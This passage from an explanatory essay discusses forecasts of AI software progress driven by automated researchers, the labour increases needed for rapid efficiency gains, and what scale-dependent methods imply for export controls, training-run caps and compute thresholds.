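The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how many experiments it would take to discover a comparable algorithm. Epoch AI's newsletter asks why researchers have not already found such improvements if they are easy to find. The question is hardest to answer for methods that already beat current ones at small scale, because they take the least compute to test and thousands of researchers have had the means to test them. It is easier to answer for ideas that need unusual insight or a very large number of small trials. Automated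 researchers could supply both without a frontier training run.

A new paradigm that needed little compute would also undermine forecasts based on today's scaling curves. Estimates of $r$, $\rho$ and the share of progress from larger runs all describe research on neural networks trained with growing amounts of compute, so they are weak evidence about the search for a different paradigm.

### How far apart the forecasts are

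Davidson's 2025 note for Forethought and Epoch AI's newsletter disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The note gives a 10–40% chance that software alone would increase effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. The newsletter leans against a software explosion, but its author gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

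Under the production function, a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year would be hard to achieve. The table gives the speed-up required, and how much more cognitive labour would provide it if $\rho$ is −0.2 and the weights are equal.

| Current progress at fixed compute | Speed-up needed | Increase in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 5 | About 54-fold |
| 3-fold a year | 10 | About 1,000-fold |
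| 1.73-fold a year | 21 | About 190,000-fold |

With $\rho = -0.4$, the ceiling of 5.7 rules out all but the top row. These figures also leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the real requirements would be higher.

A thousandfold increase in labour is conceivable. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train the first fully automated AI researchers could then run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. But they add that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would match only a few thousand people. A 190,000-fold increase would probably have to come from the feedback loop itself.

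The most useful measurement would therefore be the rate of progress at a fixed training budget. Lowering this rate from tenfold a year to 1.73-fold changes the labour required by a factor of about 3,500. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies track software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. To give early warning of an explosion, those measurements would have to separate the benefit of new methods from the growing benefit of old ones.

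The supply of hardware would probably keep growing while AI systems took over research. Eth and Davidson expect this growth to make fast progress more likely than the fixed-hardware case implies. New chips would relieve both bottlenecks, but only as quickly as companies could build and install them.

### Consequences for limits on hardware

Scale-dependent methods help the developers with the most compute more than they help others. If one developer can train with 10²⁶ FLOP and another with 10²⁴, the first has 100 times as much compute. Method B multiplies effective compute by 4 for the larger run and by 2 for the smaller, so if both developers adopt it, the ratio rises to 200, even if they learned of the method at the same time. A scale-invariant improvement would have left the ratio at 100.

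Export controls would therefore hold a country back both by limiting its compute and by reducing what it gains from new methods. But the smaller developer in the example still doubled its effective compute. Sanderson and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of advance also implies that hardware controls would slow a country's progress without stopping it.

A cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer if much of past progress came from larger runs. Forethought's notes discuss a proposed international agreement that would limit runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Its proposers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and partly for that reason they would also restrict research on algorithms. At that rate, a capped run would match a present-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 5.7 years. If new methods improve efficiency only 1.73-fold a year at a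 fixed budget, it would take about 11 years. This slower progress would weaken the case for restricting research but not remove it. Automated researchers could shorten either period.

A cap on the compute used in each training run would restrict training but leave developers more compute for experiments. Hardware that can do one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP can do 500 runs at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of these would be a full-size test, so developers would not have to extrapolate from small models to large ones. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict both training and experiments.

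The reverse policy, in which governments hold back algorithmic research while training runs keep growing, looks harder to sustain. Forethought's notes cite a proposal called *AI 2040*, under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. If method B's trend held over that range, its gain would rise from 4 to 32, which researchers would find hard to overlook even if they implemented the method badly. Similarly, the notes argue that if the Transformer had never been discovered, a poor version built today might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and anyone who tried it would still notice the improvement.

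Compute thresholds are least reliable if an explosion happens. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would soon make these thresholds outdated, because dangerous capabilities would need less and less compute. They recommend that regulators also monitor companies' research progress and test the most powerful systems that companies use internally.
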